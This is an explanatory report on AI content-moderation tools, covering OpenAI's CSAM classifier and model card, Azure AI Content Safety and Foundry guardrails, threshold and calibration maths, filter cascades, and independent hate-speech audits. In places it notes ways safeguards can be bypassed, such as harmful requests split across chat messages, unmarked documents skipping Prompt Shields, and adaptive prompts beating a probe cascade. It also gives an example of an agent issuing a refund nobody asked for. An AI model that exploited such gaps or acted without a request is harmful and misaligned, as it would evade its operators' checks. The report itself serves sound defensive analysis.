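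On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier for images, along with the other child-safety measures described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is free, but organisations must apply for access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives such reports. ROOST, which develops free safety tools, has connected the classifier to Coop, its software for reviewing and reporting content. A small company without its own safety team could therefore meet the conditions without buying software, but it would still need people to look at the images.

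The classifier's main signal indicates whether an image may be CSAM, and a second signal indicates whether that material may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has a specific signal for this. The second signal could help investigators, who need to know whether there is a real child to find. But it only indicates a possibility, and an AI-generated image can still be based on photographs of a real child.

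Developers can add the general classifier to a request for a generated answer, but they have to send images to this classifier in a separate request. To check an image generator's output, they would need to make that extra request before showing the picture.

NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. Most developers can't legally possess such images. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, they usually combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age instead. That method can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. A classifier trained on real cases can learn other signs of abuse.

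Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number that show abuse. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is the same result expressed another way. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, its precision would be 10%. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100 that showed abuse, for a precision of about 19%. This would reduce reviewers' workload, including the number of harmless private photographs they have to look at, without increasing the number of abused children found.

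Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results of their own, which measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, but only for the highest scores |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Partly precision, partly the company's rules for banning users |
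| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, for one type of image |

The 72% and the one in four could both be correct. Lower-scoring flags are more often wrong, and a company may not ban a user even when a flag is right.

### The model card and its critics

OpenAI released the classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested and where it performs badly. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Companies have had reasons not to publish one, since the laws on CSAM make testing difficult. A company that admits its tool misses some abused children also invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, which competitors avoid by publishing nothing.

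Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praise the model card's detail on how precision and recall trade off against each other. An organisation needs this information to choose a threshold and estimate how many reviewers it will need. One of the five authors, Camille François, is also at ROOST, a launch partner for the classifier, which had campaigned for model cards, so the praise is not entirely from outsiders.

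Rodriguez and colleagues also point to a serious weakness in the results. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card, so its miss rate was 2.5 to 4 times as high for images of Black people. They warn that, if the test images resemble real ones, the abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and say it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

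An operator could lower the threshold to catch more of the missed images, but reviewers would then see more harmless images of every group. OpenAI's comparison with its older tool doesn't show whether the gap is new. Both tools detect about the same total number of abusive images, but detection could have improved for one group and worsened for another without changing that total.

The reasons for the gap are unclear, partly because the card groups people by estimated race, using US racial categories that Rodriguez and colleagues point out do not measure physical appearance. Two children in the same category can have very different skin tones, so the figures can't show whether the classifier has trouble with darker skin or with something else the images have in common. OpenAI also depends on datasets from other organisations and may not be able to fix the problem by itself. Classifiers trained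 on other collections, such as the UK's database of child abuse images, probably have different strengths and weaknesses. A customer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of the 61.3% might choose one with a wider gap that its developer has never published.

The card lists other weak points, according to ROOST. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. OpenAI cautions that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abuse images are much rarer. It calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems, which no single company could run. ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of these tools, led by its first scientific fellow, Rebecca Portnoff.

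## How Azure AI Content Safety works

Developers can use Microsoft's moderation classifiers in two ways. They can call Azure AI Content Safety directly and act on the results themselves, much as with OpenAI's Moderation API. If they run a model through Foundry, they can instead have Foundry check and block content using a guardrail, which is a named set of filter settings applied to a model or agent.

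### The standalone service and Foundry's guardrails

| | Standalone service | Foundry guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a check | The application's own code | Foundry, on each request |
| What happens to harmful content | The application decides | Foundry blocks it or only reports it |
| What it covers | Any text or image the developer sends | Models sold by Azure, except audio models, and agents built in Foundry |
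| Status | Available, with some detectors in preview | Available for models, in preview for agents as of June 2026 |

Microsoft has changed the names several times. It called the built-in filters "content filters" until it extended them to agents and renamed them guardrails (Microsoft, 2025). The product page for the standalone service now calls it Foundry Safety, but the developer documentation still uses Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes Foundry Safety as a wider package that includes guardrails, tools for testing them, a dashboard that shows which agents break company policy, and "agent controls", a rules engine that also works outside Foundry.

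In *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety and Azure*, Jonathan (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Content Safety and Azure's guardrails were the same product. A support moderator replied that guardrails call Content Safety's classifiers, and that Microsoft charges for those checks but not for the guardrail itself. The moderator also said that guardrails lack image moderation, but Microsoft's guide to guardrail severity levels covers both images and text.

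### A text call

A developer can send the standalone service up to 10,000 characters at a time and can specify the harm categories to check (all four by default), any blocklists to apply and the severity scale to use. For the sample message "I hate you" in Microsoft's *QuickStart*, the service returns a severity level of 2 for hate and 0 for sexual content, violence and self-harm.

The reply contains no overall flag, so the application has to compare each level with a threshold and decide what to do. Microsoft's test page shows "Accepted" or "Rejected" based on the limits the developer has set on the page.

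Unless the developer asks for the full 0 to 7 scale, the service returns the shortened one, which always rounds down.

| Full scale | Shortened scale | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | Safe |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | Low |
| 4 or 5 | 4 | Medium |
| 6 or 7 | 6 | High |

Rounding scores to the shortened scale can hide a useful difference. Microsoft's definitions give "I hate you" as an example of level 2 for hate and a complaint that everyone in some identity group is aggressive as an example of level 3, but the shortened scale returns 2 for both. A gaming company that tolerates quarrels but not prejudice would need the full scale to separate them.

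A developer can tell the service to stop analysing a message as soon as it matches a blocklist, so that the harm classifiers don't run. Microsoft's C# sample code substitutes 0 for any category missing from the reply. If a developer added the blocklist option to that code, it could record a message containing a forbidden word as safe, because the match would stop the classifiers from scoring it.

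Image files can be up to 4 MB. Another checker, in preview, analyzes an image and its text together. Microsoft's example of medium-severity hate is an ordinary photo of someone with Parkinson's disease, captioned with a joke about being friended and unfriended 45 times in 15 seconds. Neither the photo nor the caption would be offensive alone. The harm definitions for this checker cover all four categories, but Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, an older document on the service's uses and limits, mentions only hate.

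### One message at three settings

Microsoft gives "Some people just need to be slapped" as an example of level 3 for violence, which counts as low severity. The table shows how a Foundry guardrail handles this sentence at each setting, assuming the classifier also rates it as low severity.

| Violence setting | Severity levels it blocks | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high | Blocked |
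| Medium | Medium and high | Allowed |
| High | High only | Allowed |

The setting is the lowest severity that the filter acts on, so the low setting blocks the most. No setting blocks content graded safe.

The default setting for text models is medium, which blocks content at level 4 and above. The medium and low settings would both block Microsoft's example for level 4, a claim that victims of abuse deserve to be hit.

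The default setting also allows some content that Microsoft itself calls harmful. The *Transparency Note* illustrates a correct detection with the insult "you are an idiot", which the service grades 2 for hate and "correctly rejects". A guardrail at the default setting would allow it. Microsoft may well be right not to block every insult by default, but an operator who wants the filter to stop such abuse has to choose the low setting.

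In June 2026 two Microsoft guides still had the labels backwards, calling the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive". The guides correctly describe which severity levels each setting flags, and those descriptions match the filter's documented default behaviour.

The same confusion affects Microsoft's advice. Its troubleshooting section lists the high setting as a possible cause when a guardrail blocks legitimate content, but switching from high to medium would block more. The configuration guide recommends starting with a restrictive guardrail and relaxing it later, but it says to do this by beginning with higher thresholds and lowering them, which would start with the weakest filter and tighten it at each step. The *Transparency Note* correctly warns that severity limits flag a lot of harmless content when set too low and let harmful content through when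 set too high.

### Defaults and who can change them

Every model deployment in Foundry starts with a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2. It filters prompts and answers at medium severity for all four harm categories, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. The default for image models is stricter, at low severity, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Operators can't edit the default guardrail, but they can create their own and assign it instead. An agent uses its model's guardrail until someone assigns it a different one.

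Microsoft calls the detectors for attacks and copyrighted material optional, so an operator who relies on one should check that the guardrail includes it. Foundry makes this fairly easy by listing the default controls whenever someone creates a new guardrail.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They apply through a form, and US government customers use a separate one. Everyone else can adjust the filters on prompts and answers but can't remove them, so their loosest option is to block only high-severity content. These restrictions apply to guardrails but not to the standalone service, where developers choose when to call the service and can ignore its results.

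A developer can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in a header, a line of settings sent with the request. A publisher could use this to apply looser settings to a crime novelist than to schoolchildren using the same model. The option doesn't work for chats that include images. Foundry uses the default guardrail for those, so a company that applied its strictest settings this way would lose them whenever a user attached a picture.

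In a large organisation, the person who configures a model may not be the person responsible for its safety. Microsoft lets administrators set minimum guardrail requirements for every model deployment in a subscription, the account through which a company pays for Azure. A new dashboard shows which deployments and agents don't meet those requirements. A single request can override its deployment's guardrail, so administrators should also check which other guardrails exist and which applications use them.

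### What the filter reads and how it blocks

Although a chat request usually contains the earlier conversation, Foundry checks only the latest user message for the four harm categories and for user prompt attacks. It will normally have checked each earlier message when it was new, but it doesn't judge the messages together. Someone could ask for the ingredients of a weapon in one message and the assembly steps in another, wording each to look harmless. The check on the model's answer might still catch the result.

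Unlike a blocked prompt, a blocked answer arrives with the usual success code, and only the `finish_reason` field, which is set to `content_filter`, shows that it was blocked. A company that counts only errors would therefore miss its blocked answers. If an application requests several alternative answers, Foundry can block one and return the others as usual.

When an application streams answers, the same field appears in the last piece of a blocked answer. The filter can't remove text already on the user's screen, so the application has to do that. Turning streaming off mostly avoids the problem, although Microsoft notes that in rare cases part of a long answer can still come back.

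An operator can also let content through and only record it. Foundry then returns annotations that show the severity level for each harm category and whether the filter blocked anything. A team could use them to see how many more messages a stricter setting would block before adopting it. For agents, the only option is to both annotate and block.

### The other detectors

Several detectors look for problems outside the four harm categories. Most return a yes-or-no result with no severity level, so an operator can switch them on or off but can't adjust their sensitivity.

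| Detector | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | A user's prompt and up to five documents | Whether it found an attack | Available |
| Protected material for text | A model's answer | Whether it matches known text | Available |
| Protected material for code | A model's answer | Whether it matches public code, with a link and licence | Available |
| Groundedness | An answer and its source documents | Whether the sources support the answer | Preview |
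| Blocklists | Text and the customer's lists | The matching term and its list | Available |
| Custom categories | Text, or images in one version | Whether it matches the customer's category | Preview |
| Task adherence | A conversation and an agent's tool use | Whether the tool use fits the request | Preview in Foundry |

Foundry also has a preview detector for personal data. Microsoft offers previews without any guarantee of service and advises against using them in production.

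#### Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields checks for user prompt attacks and for attacks hidden in documents. The standalone service accepts up to 10,000 characters for the prompt and another 10,000 for all documents combined. A long contract would need several calls, and an attack split between two of them might be harder to recognise.

Foundry can check a document in a chat request for hidden instructions only if the developer marks where the document begins and ends. The developer must also convert special characters, such as accented letters and line breaks, into codes that the safety system can parse. If a developer pastes a web page into the prompt without these steps, the page goes to the model without that check, even when the detector is on.

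#### Protected material

The text detector needs at least 110 characters, so it can't check a single line of a song. It compares the model's answers with a collection of known texts, and copyright owners can ask Microsoft to add theirs. A novel that isn't in the collection produces no match, however closely the model copies it.

The code detector compares answers with public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When it finds a match, it can return an example of where the code appeared and its licence. Microsoft recommends showing users this citation. The detector is optional, but Microsoft warns that a company may need to keep it on to qualify for the Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against some copyright claims.

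#### Groundedness

A statement is grounded if the source documents support it. If the online pharmacy's chatbot answers questions from a medicine's leaflet, the detector should flag any dose that the leaflet doesn't mention, even if that dose is medically correct. It should also pass a dangerous dose that appears in the leaflet because of a misprint. The detector checks only whether the model kept to its sources, so the pharmacy remains responsible for their accuracy.

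The standalone groundedness detector accepts up to 55,000 characters of source material and 7,500 characters of answer and question. As a guardrail, groundedness detection is available in four Azure regions, works only when the application streams its answers, and has no effect if an operator adds it to an agent's guardrail.

#### Blocklists and custom categories

A customer can attach several blocklists to one call, and the response identifies the exact term that matched. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the service has built-in lists. The FAQ says it has none, but the service overview describes built-in profanity lists in Content Safety Studio, the website for testing the service. Foundry's filters also offer a profanity list. A developer who calls the standalone service therefore can't count on it to check for swear words unless the request names a list.

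Custom categories come in two versions. In the standard version, a customer writes a definition of the category, uploads examples and trains a classifier. Microsoft uses the definition to generate more training data, so a vague definition can spoil the training even if the examples are good. The trained classifier accepts 1,000 characters at a time, a tenth of the limit for the harm categories, so a two-page letter would take several calls. The rapid version is for new kinds of harmful content that an operator needs to catch quickly, and it can match images as well as text.

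A support moderator told Jonathan that guardrails could not use custom categories, so customers had to call the standalone service for them. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) now lists guardrails with custom rules as a private preview, available only to selected customers.

#### Task adherence

Task adherence checks what an agent does, not whether the language is harmful. The detector looks for tool use that doesn't fit the conversation, is unintended or comes too early. If a customer asks the pharmacy how refunds work and its agent immediately issues one, the agent has acted without a request, even though every word involved may be harmless. None of OpenAI's 13 categories would cover this.

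The detector can process up to 100,000 characters, enough for a long conversation with many tool calls. Microsoft's service overview labels it a preview in one place but omits the label in another. Foundry's guide lists it as a preview for both models and agents.

### What Microsoft discloses about accuracy

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives no error rates. It defines false positives and false negatives and states that no single accuracy estimate could apply to every use of the service. Precision does depend on the base rate and on what each customer counts as harmful, but Microsoft could still publish results on a named test set. OpenAI gives an AUPRC for each of its 13 categories but no error rates at its built-in thresholds, while Microsoft's note gives neither. Customers who want figures for Azure have to rely on outside tests or run their own.

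In its note, Microsoft says the service may misjudge words whose meaning depends on context, miss harmful content in edited or unclear images, and lag behind new slang. It also advises that shorter texts give more accurate results. It doesn't quantify any of this, so a customer can't tell whether splitting a 5,000-character message would improve accuracy overall, given the lost context.

Parts of the note are out of date or seem inconsistent with the product. It gives a limit of 1,000 characters per call, but the current limit is 10,000. It also says the service gives "clear and understandable explanations" of why it flagged something, but a text call returns only category names, severity numbers and any blocklist matches. A user who asks why a message was blocked could learn that it scored 4 for violence, but not which words led to that score.

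Microsoft has trained and tested the harm classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many others, but that quality varies and customers should test them. It publishes no scores for any language, including these eight. The groundedness, protected material and standard custom category features work only in English, so a company could use Azure to check a chatbot's German answers for hate but not for copied song lyrics.

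The note tells customers to check whether errors affect some groups of people more than others, but it gives no results by group. For general testing, it suggests starting with about 50 texts or images per category and repeating the process. A sample of 50 can expose a serious problem but is too small to give a reliable error rate. If the filter caught 45 of 50 harmful texts, its true recall could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. If it flagged none of 50 harmless texts, its false positive rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly block 6,000 messages a day in a chatbot that receives 100,000 harmless ones.

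Customers also need to repeat their tests, because Microsoft can adjust the classifiers behind Foundry's filters without changing the API's version number. OpenAI, by contrast, lets developers request a dated version of its classifier.

Microsoft recommends using the service to support human judgement and advises against fully automating decisions. It also recommends having reviewers correct mistakes and help people who believe the filter wrongly flagged their content. A guardrail at its default settings blocks messages without human review, so a company that follows this advice has to build its own review and complaints processes.

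## Setting thresholds and combining filters

### When harm is rare

Self-harm came up in 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled in 2022. At that base rate, a million prompts include 400 that involve self-harm and 999,600 that don't. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 360 of the 400 and wrongly flags 9,996 of the others. Its precision is 360 ÷ 10,356, or about 3.5%, so a reviewer would read about 29 flagged prompts, on average, to find one real case.

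With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly flags about 1,000 prompts and its precision rises to about 26%. If each flag takes a minute to review, the work falls from 173 hours to 23. Perfect recall would help much less, raising precision from 3.5% to only 3.8%. For any recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

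OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. For the rarer category, the filter with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision below 1%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

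Rarity also makes filters hard to test, because the false positive rate has to be very low. To be 95% confident that this rate is no higher than 0.1%, a tester would need to run the filter on about 3,000 harmless texts without a single false flag. An operator also cannot estimate how common self-harm is by counting flags, because the filter with a 1% false positive rate flags 1.04% of all prompts, 26 times the true share.

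A low false positive rate per message can still affect many people. At a rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

### What each mistake costs

Low precision may be acceptable if a false positive does little damage. If the online pharmacy's chatbot shows a helpline number to a parent who only wanted to know a safe dose, the parent loses a few seconds. Failing to show it to someone planning an overdose could be far worse.

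Suppose a message has probability *p* of being harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the message costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average, and letting it through costs *p* × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − *p*) × c_FP ≤ *p* × c_FN

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a monetary value on either mistake. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

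The rule applies to each message, so a filter can be worth having overall even if its threshold is wrong. For example, a false flag might count as 1 and a miss as 50, and a higher threshold might reduce recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%.

| Setting | Misses | False flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Lower threshold | 40 | 9,996 | 11,996 |
| Higher threshold | 120 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

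The higher threshold is better even though it misses three times as many cases. Moving to the lower one would catch 80 more cases but add about 9,000 false flags. Fewer than 1% of the additional flags would be correct, and the rule requires at least 2%.

Because harmless messages are so common, an operator may need to give the false positive rate more weight than the miss rate, even when each miss has a much higher cost than each false positive. In this example, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate adds 9,996 to the total cost, while the same rise in the miss rate adds 200. Google DeepMind gave false positives the most weight when it set thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Such requests closely resemble ordinary defensive security work, so false positives are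 hard to avoid.

How harmful each kind of error is also depends on what the application does with a flag. A threshold of 0.02 might suit showing a helpline message. If wrongly locking an account were four times as harmful as failing to lock one that should be locked, the threshold for locking would be 0.8. The same classifier can be used for both actions, with a different threshold for each.

Any threshold on a probability implies a judgment about how bad a false positive is relative to a miss, even though many people would object to comparing an annoyed customer with a missed suicide threat. An operator who flags messages only above 0.9 is treating a false positive as nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone intended that ratio.

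### Whether a score is a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but a classifier's scores are probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often texts with that score are actually unwanted. A classifier can rank texts well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score in a calibrated classifier would leave the order of the texts and the AUPRC unchanged, but the scores would no longer be calibrated. OpenAI says that its Moderation API's scores are calibrated, but the AUPRC figures it publishes can't confirm this.

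Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping a model's verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 60 right, or 75%. It gives another 20 with 60% confidence and gets 12 right, or 60%. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 points.

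*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. On prompts disguised to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

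The researchers also replaced the chatbot's answer with a single space and had Llama Guard 3 classify the blank answer. The model gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the user's prompt was safe and 16% when it was unsafe, although a blank answer is harmless either way. An answer's score can therefore partly reflect the prompt.

Newer models still have the problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared guard models with their own LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how well a text fits the label "safe" and how well it fits "unsafe". Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard, with an average AUPRC of 94.1% against 92.7%. But its calibration error was higher, at 13.8% against 8.8%, and its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was about two points lower.

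#### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing a model's raw values by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the value for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the value for "safe", the score is 0.98. Dividing both values by 2 lowers the score to 0.88 but doesn't change how texts rank by score. Liu and colleagues chose each model's constant on one dataset and applied it to the others, with mixed results. The average error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for the first Llama Guard but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best-calibrated model on that task.

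A change in the base rate can matter much more. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, which is simplest in odds. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts involve self-harm. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where only one prompt in 2,500 involves self-harm, the odds are about 2,500 times lower, and the probability is 0.0036. To reach a probability of 0.02, a prompt would need a score of 0.98. An operator who applied the threshold of 0.02 directly to the raw scores would flag far too many prompts.

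The formula assumes that real traffic differs from the test set only in its proportion of harmful texts. Test sets often contain unusually tricky harmless texts, so the real probability could be higher than 0.36%. A safer method is to score real traffic and have people label texts from several narrow score ranges. This takes a lot of labelling, since 500 texts from the range where 2% are harmful would contain only about ten harmful ones.

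### Two filters on the same message

Suppose filter A has a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 1%, and filter B has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 2%. The system flags a message if either filter flags it. If the filters' errors are independent, both miss a harmful message with probability 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, so the combined recall is 0.94. A harmless message goes unflagged only if both filters pass it, which has probability 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.9702, so the combined false positive rate is 2.98%.

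If the operator requires both filters to flag a prompt, recall is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and the false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. The table shows the effect on a million prompts, of which 400 involve self-harm.

| Rule | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 280 | 9,996 | 2.7% |
| B alone | 320 | 19,992 | 1.6% |
| Either flags | 376 | 29,788 | 1.2% |
| Both flag | 224 | 200 | 53% |

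An operator can use both rules at once, for example by blocking a message when both filters flag it and sending it for a closer look when only one does.

Filters often miss the same harmful messages, especially if they were trained on the same public datasets. Suppose 10% of harmful messages are in a form that both filters always miss, and their errors on the rest are independent. A's recall is still 0.7 and B's is still 0.8, but the recall from flagging a message when either filter does falls from 0.94 to about 0.88, so about twice as many harmful messages get through. In the worst case, A catches nothing that B misses, and the combined recall is B's 0.8.

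Requiring both filters to agree helps less when they flag the same harmless messages. If B flags every harmless message that A flags, this rule leaves 9,996 false flags instead of 200. An operator can check for overlap by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting the errors they share. A blocklist and a classifier will probably share fewer errors than two classifiers trained on similar data.

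### Cascades

Running a large model on every message is slow and expensive. A cascade starts with cheap checks and sends only the messages they can't resolve to more expensive checks. A typical order is written rules, a small classifier, a large language model and then a human reviewer.

The next table continues the self-harm example without the rules. The small classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Of the prompts it passes on, the large model flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

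| Stage | Prompts received | Self-harm among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.04% |
| Large model | 10,356 | 360 | 3.5% |
| Human reviewer | 824 | 324 | 39% |

The large model checks about 1% of the traffic, and the reviewer gets 824 prompts instead of 10,356. But 76 of the 400 real cases never reach the reviewer, including 40 that the small classifier missed and so never passed to the large model. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, since later stages can correct its false positives but not its misses.

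A cascade can also use two thresholds, so that the small classifier decides the clearest cases, both harmless and harmful. Kramár and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot model's internal activations. The cascade passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a large language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The cascade did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to get past it.

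A cascade works best when the small model passes on the cases it would get wrong and the large model gets those cases right. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) presents a theorem that the benefit over sending cases to the large model at random depends on how closely the decision to pass a case on is associated with each model's errors. In its tests of general-purpose language models, the best first stage was Llama 3.1 405B, which did relatively poorly by itself but was better at checking its own answers. An overconfident classifier makes a poor first stage because it settles cases that it should pass on.

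In TikTok's cascade for videos, the first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and filters out 97.5% of the traffic before the large model runs. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced computing to 1.5% of what checking every video would need, and that the system took automatic action on 41% more content than before. The main test set was drawn from videos that the first stage had passed on to the large model, so its accuracy figures leave out any harmful videos the first stage missed. The researchers acknowledge that such misses remain a risk.

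### DoorDash's SafeChat

DoorDash, a US food delivery company, uses a cascade called SafeChat to check messages between customers and couriers. People write these messages, but the same design could check a chatbot's prompts and answers. The original 2022 version relied mainly on keyword matching, according to Customer Experience Dive. By 2026 DoorDash was handling more than 4 million chat messages, 400,000 calls and 200,000 images a day, according to Pereira's conference talk *SafeChat*, published that August.

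*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a post on DoorDash's engineering blog, describes how the company combined three models in a cascade to moderate chat messages. DoorDash had considered sending every message to a large language model, but each call took 2 to 10 seconds on average, too slow for a live chat, and 4 million calls a day would have cost too much. In the cascade, a free moderation API with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast, cheap language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one checked what remained. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two models.

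| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rules | Remove empty messages and common pleasantries, and send images to a separate check |
| Small classifier | Clears most messages in under 300 milliseconds and passes on those with an unsafe score above 0.5 |
| Large language model | Scores threats, profanity and sexual content, adding up to about three seconds |
| Automatic action | Censors or blocks the message, or offers to cancel the order, depending on the scores |
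| Human reviewer | Handles severe or repeated offences |

DoorDash asks the language model for scores instead of a yes-or-no answer so that it can match the response to the severity. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insult entirely. It also lets the recipient of a threat cancel the order without paying.

The small classifier has no fee per call, but DoorDash pays for the servers and for training, and it had trained nine versions by the time of the talk. The savings on the language model are hard to estimate because the two accounts differ. According to the blog post, the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day for the language model. In the talk, Pereira says the language model handles "less than 10%", which could mean as many as 400,000 a day. The talk also puts unsafe messages at a small single-digit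 percentage of the total. If so, a cascade that passed on only 0.2% would miss most of them, so the figures probably come from different periods or use different definitions of unsafe.

DoorDash reports in a blog post that low- and medium-severity incidents involving verbal abuse fell by about half after it introduced SafeChat. This figure is more informative than a benchmark score because it measures what happened to customers and couriers. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company could have contributed, and it doesn't show how many harmless messages SafeChat blocked.

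The small classifier caused two problems. DoorDash first trained it on ordinary messages and on messages that had led to complaints, most of which were extreme. Its scores were almost all very high or very low, which left little room to adjust the threshold. Adding milder examples, graded with the help of a moderation API, produced more gradual scores. Later, the classifier cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they never reached the language model, which might have recognised them. DoorDash learned of such misses only when people reported incidents, and it then collected examples and retrained the classifier.

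DoorDash tests changes to its cascades on past messages that people have labelled. Pereira recommends about 1,000 examples, because reviewers given more became careless. That may be enough for verbal abuse, which is fairly common in DoorDash's chats. But if self-harm makes up 0.04% of messages, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no cases, so an operator would have to add known examples to measure recall.

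## What independent tests have found

Without error rates from OpenAI or Microsoft, companies depend on outside tests to learn how often these vendors' general filters fail. Testers decide which of their examples are harmful, and they rarely follow a vendor's written definitions. A poor score can mean that a filter missed content its developer built it to find, or that the testers defined harm differently.

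### Hate without slurs

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four sets of English texts, each about half hateful and half acceptable. ToxiGen and SBIC focus on implicit hate, which conveys prejudice without slurs or open insults. One ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain more explicit hate.

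In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hateful texts the service missed, and the second is the share of acceptable texts it flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| Google Natural Language API | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
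| OpenAI Moderation API | 56% / 3% (corrected) | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
| Perspective API | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate speech in the two datasets of implicit hate than in the two datasets of explicit hate. On HateXplain, even the best service wrongly flagged about two in five acceptable posts.

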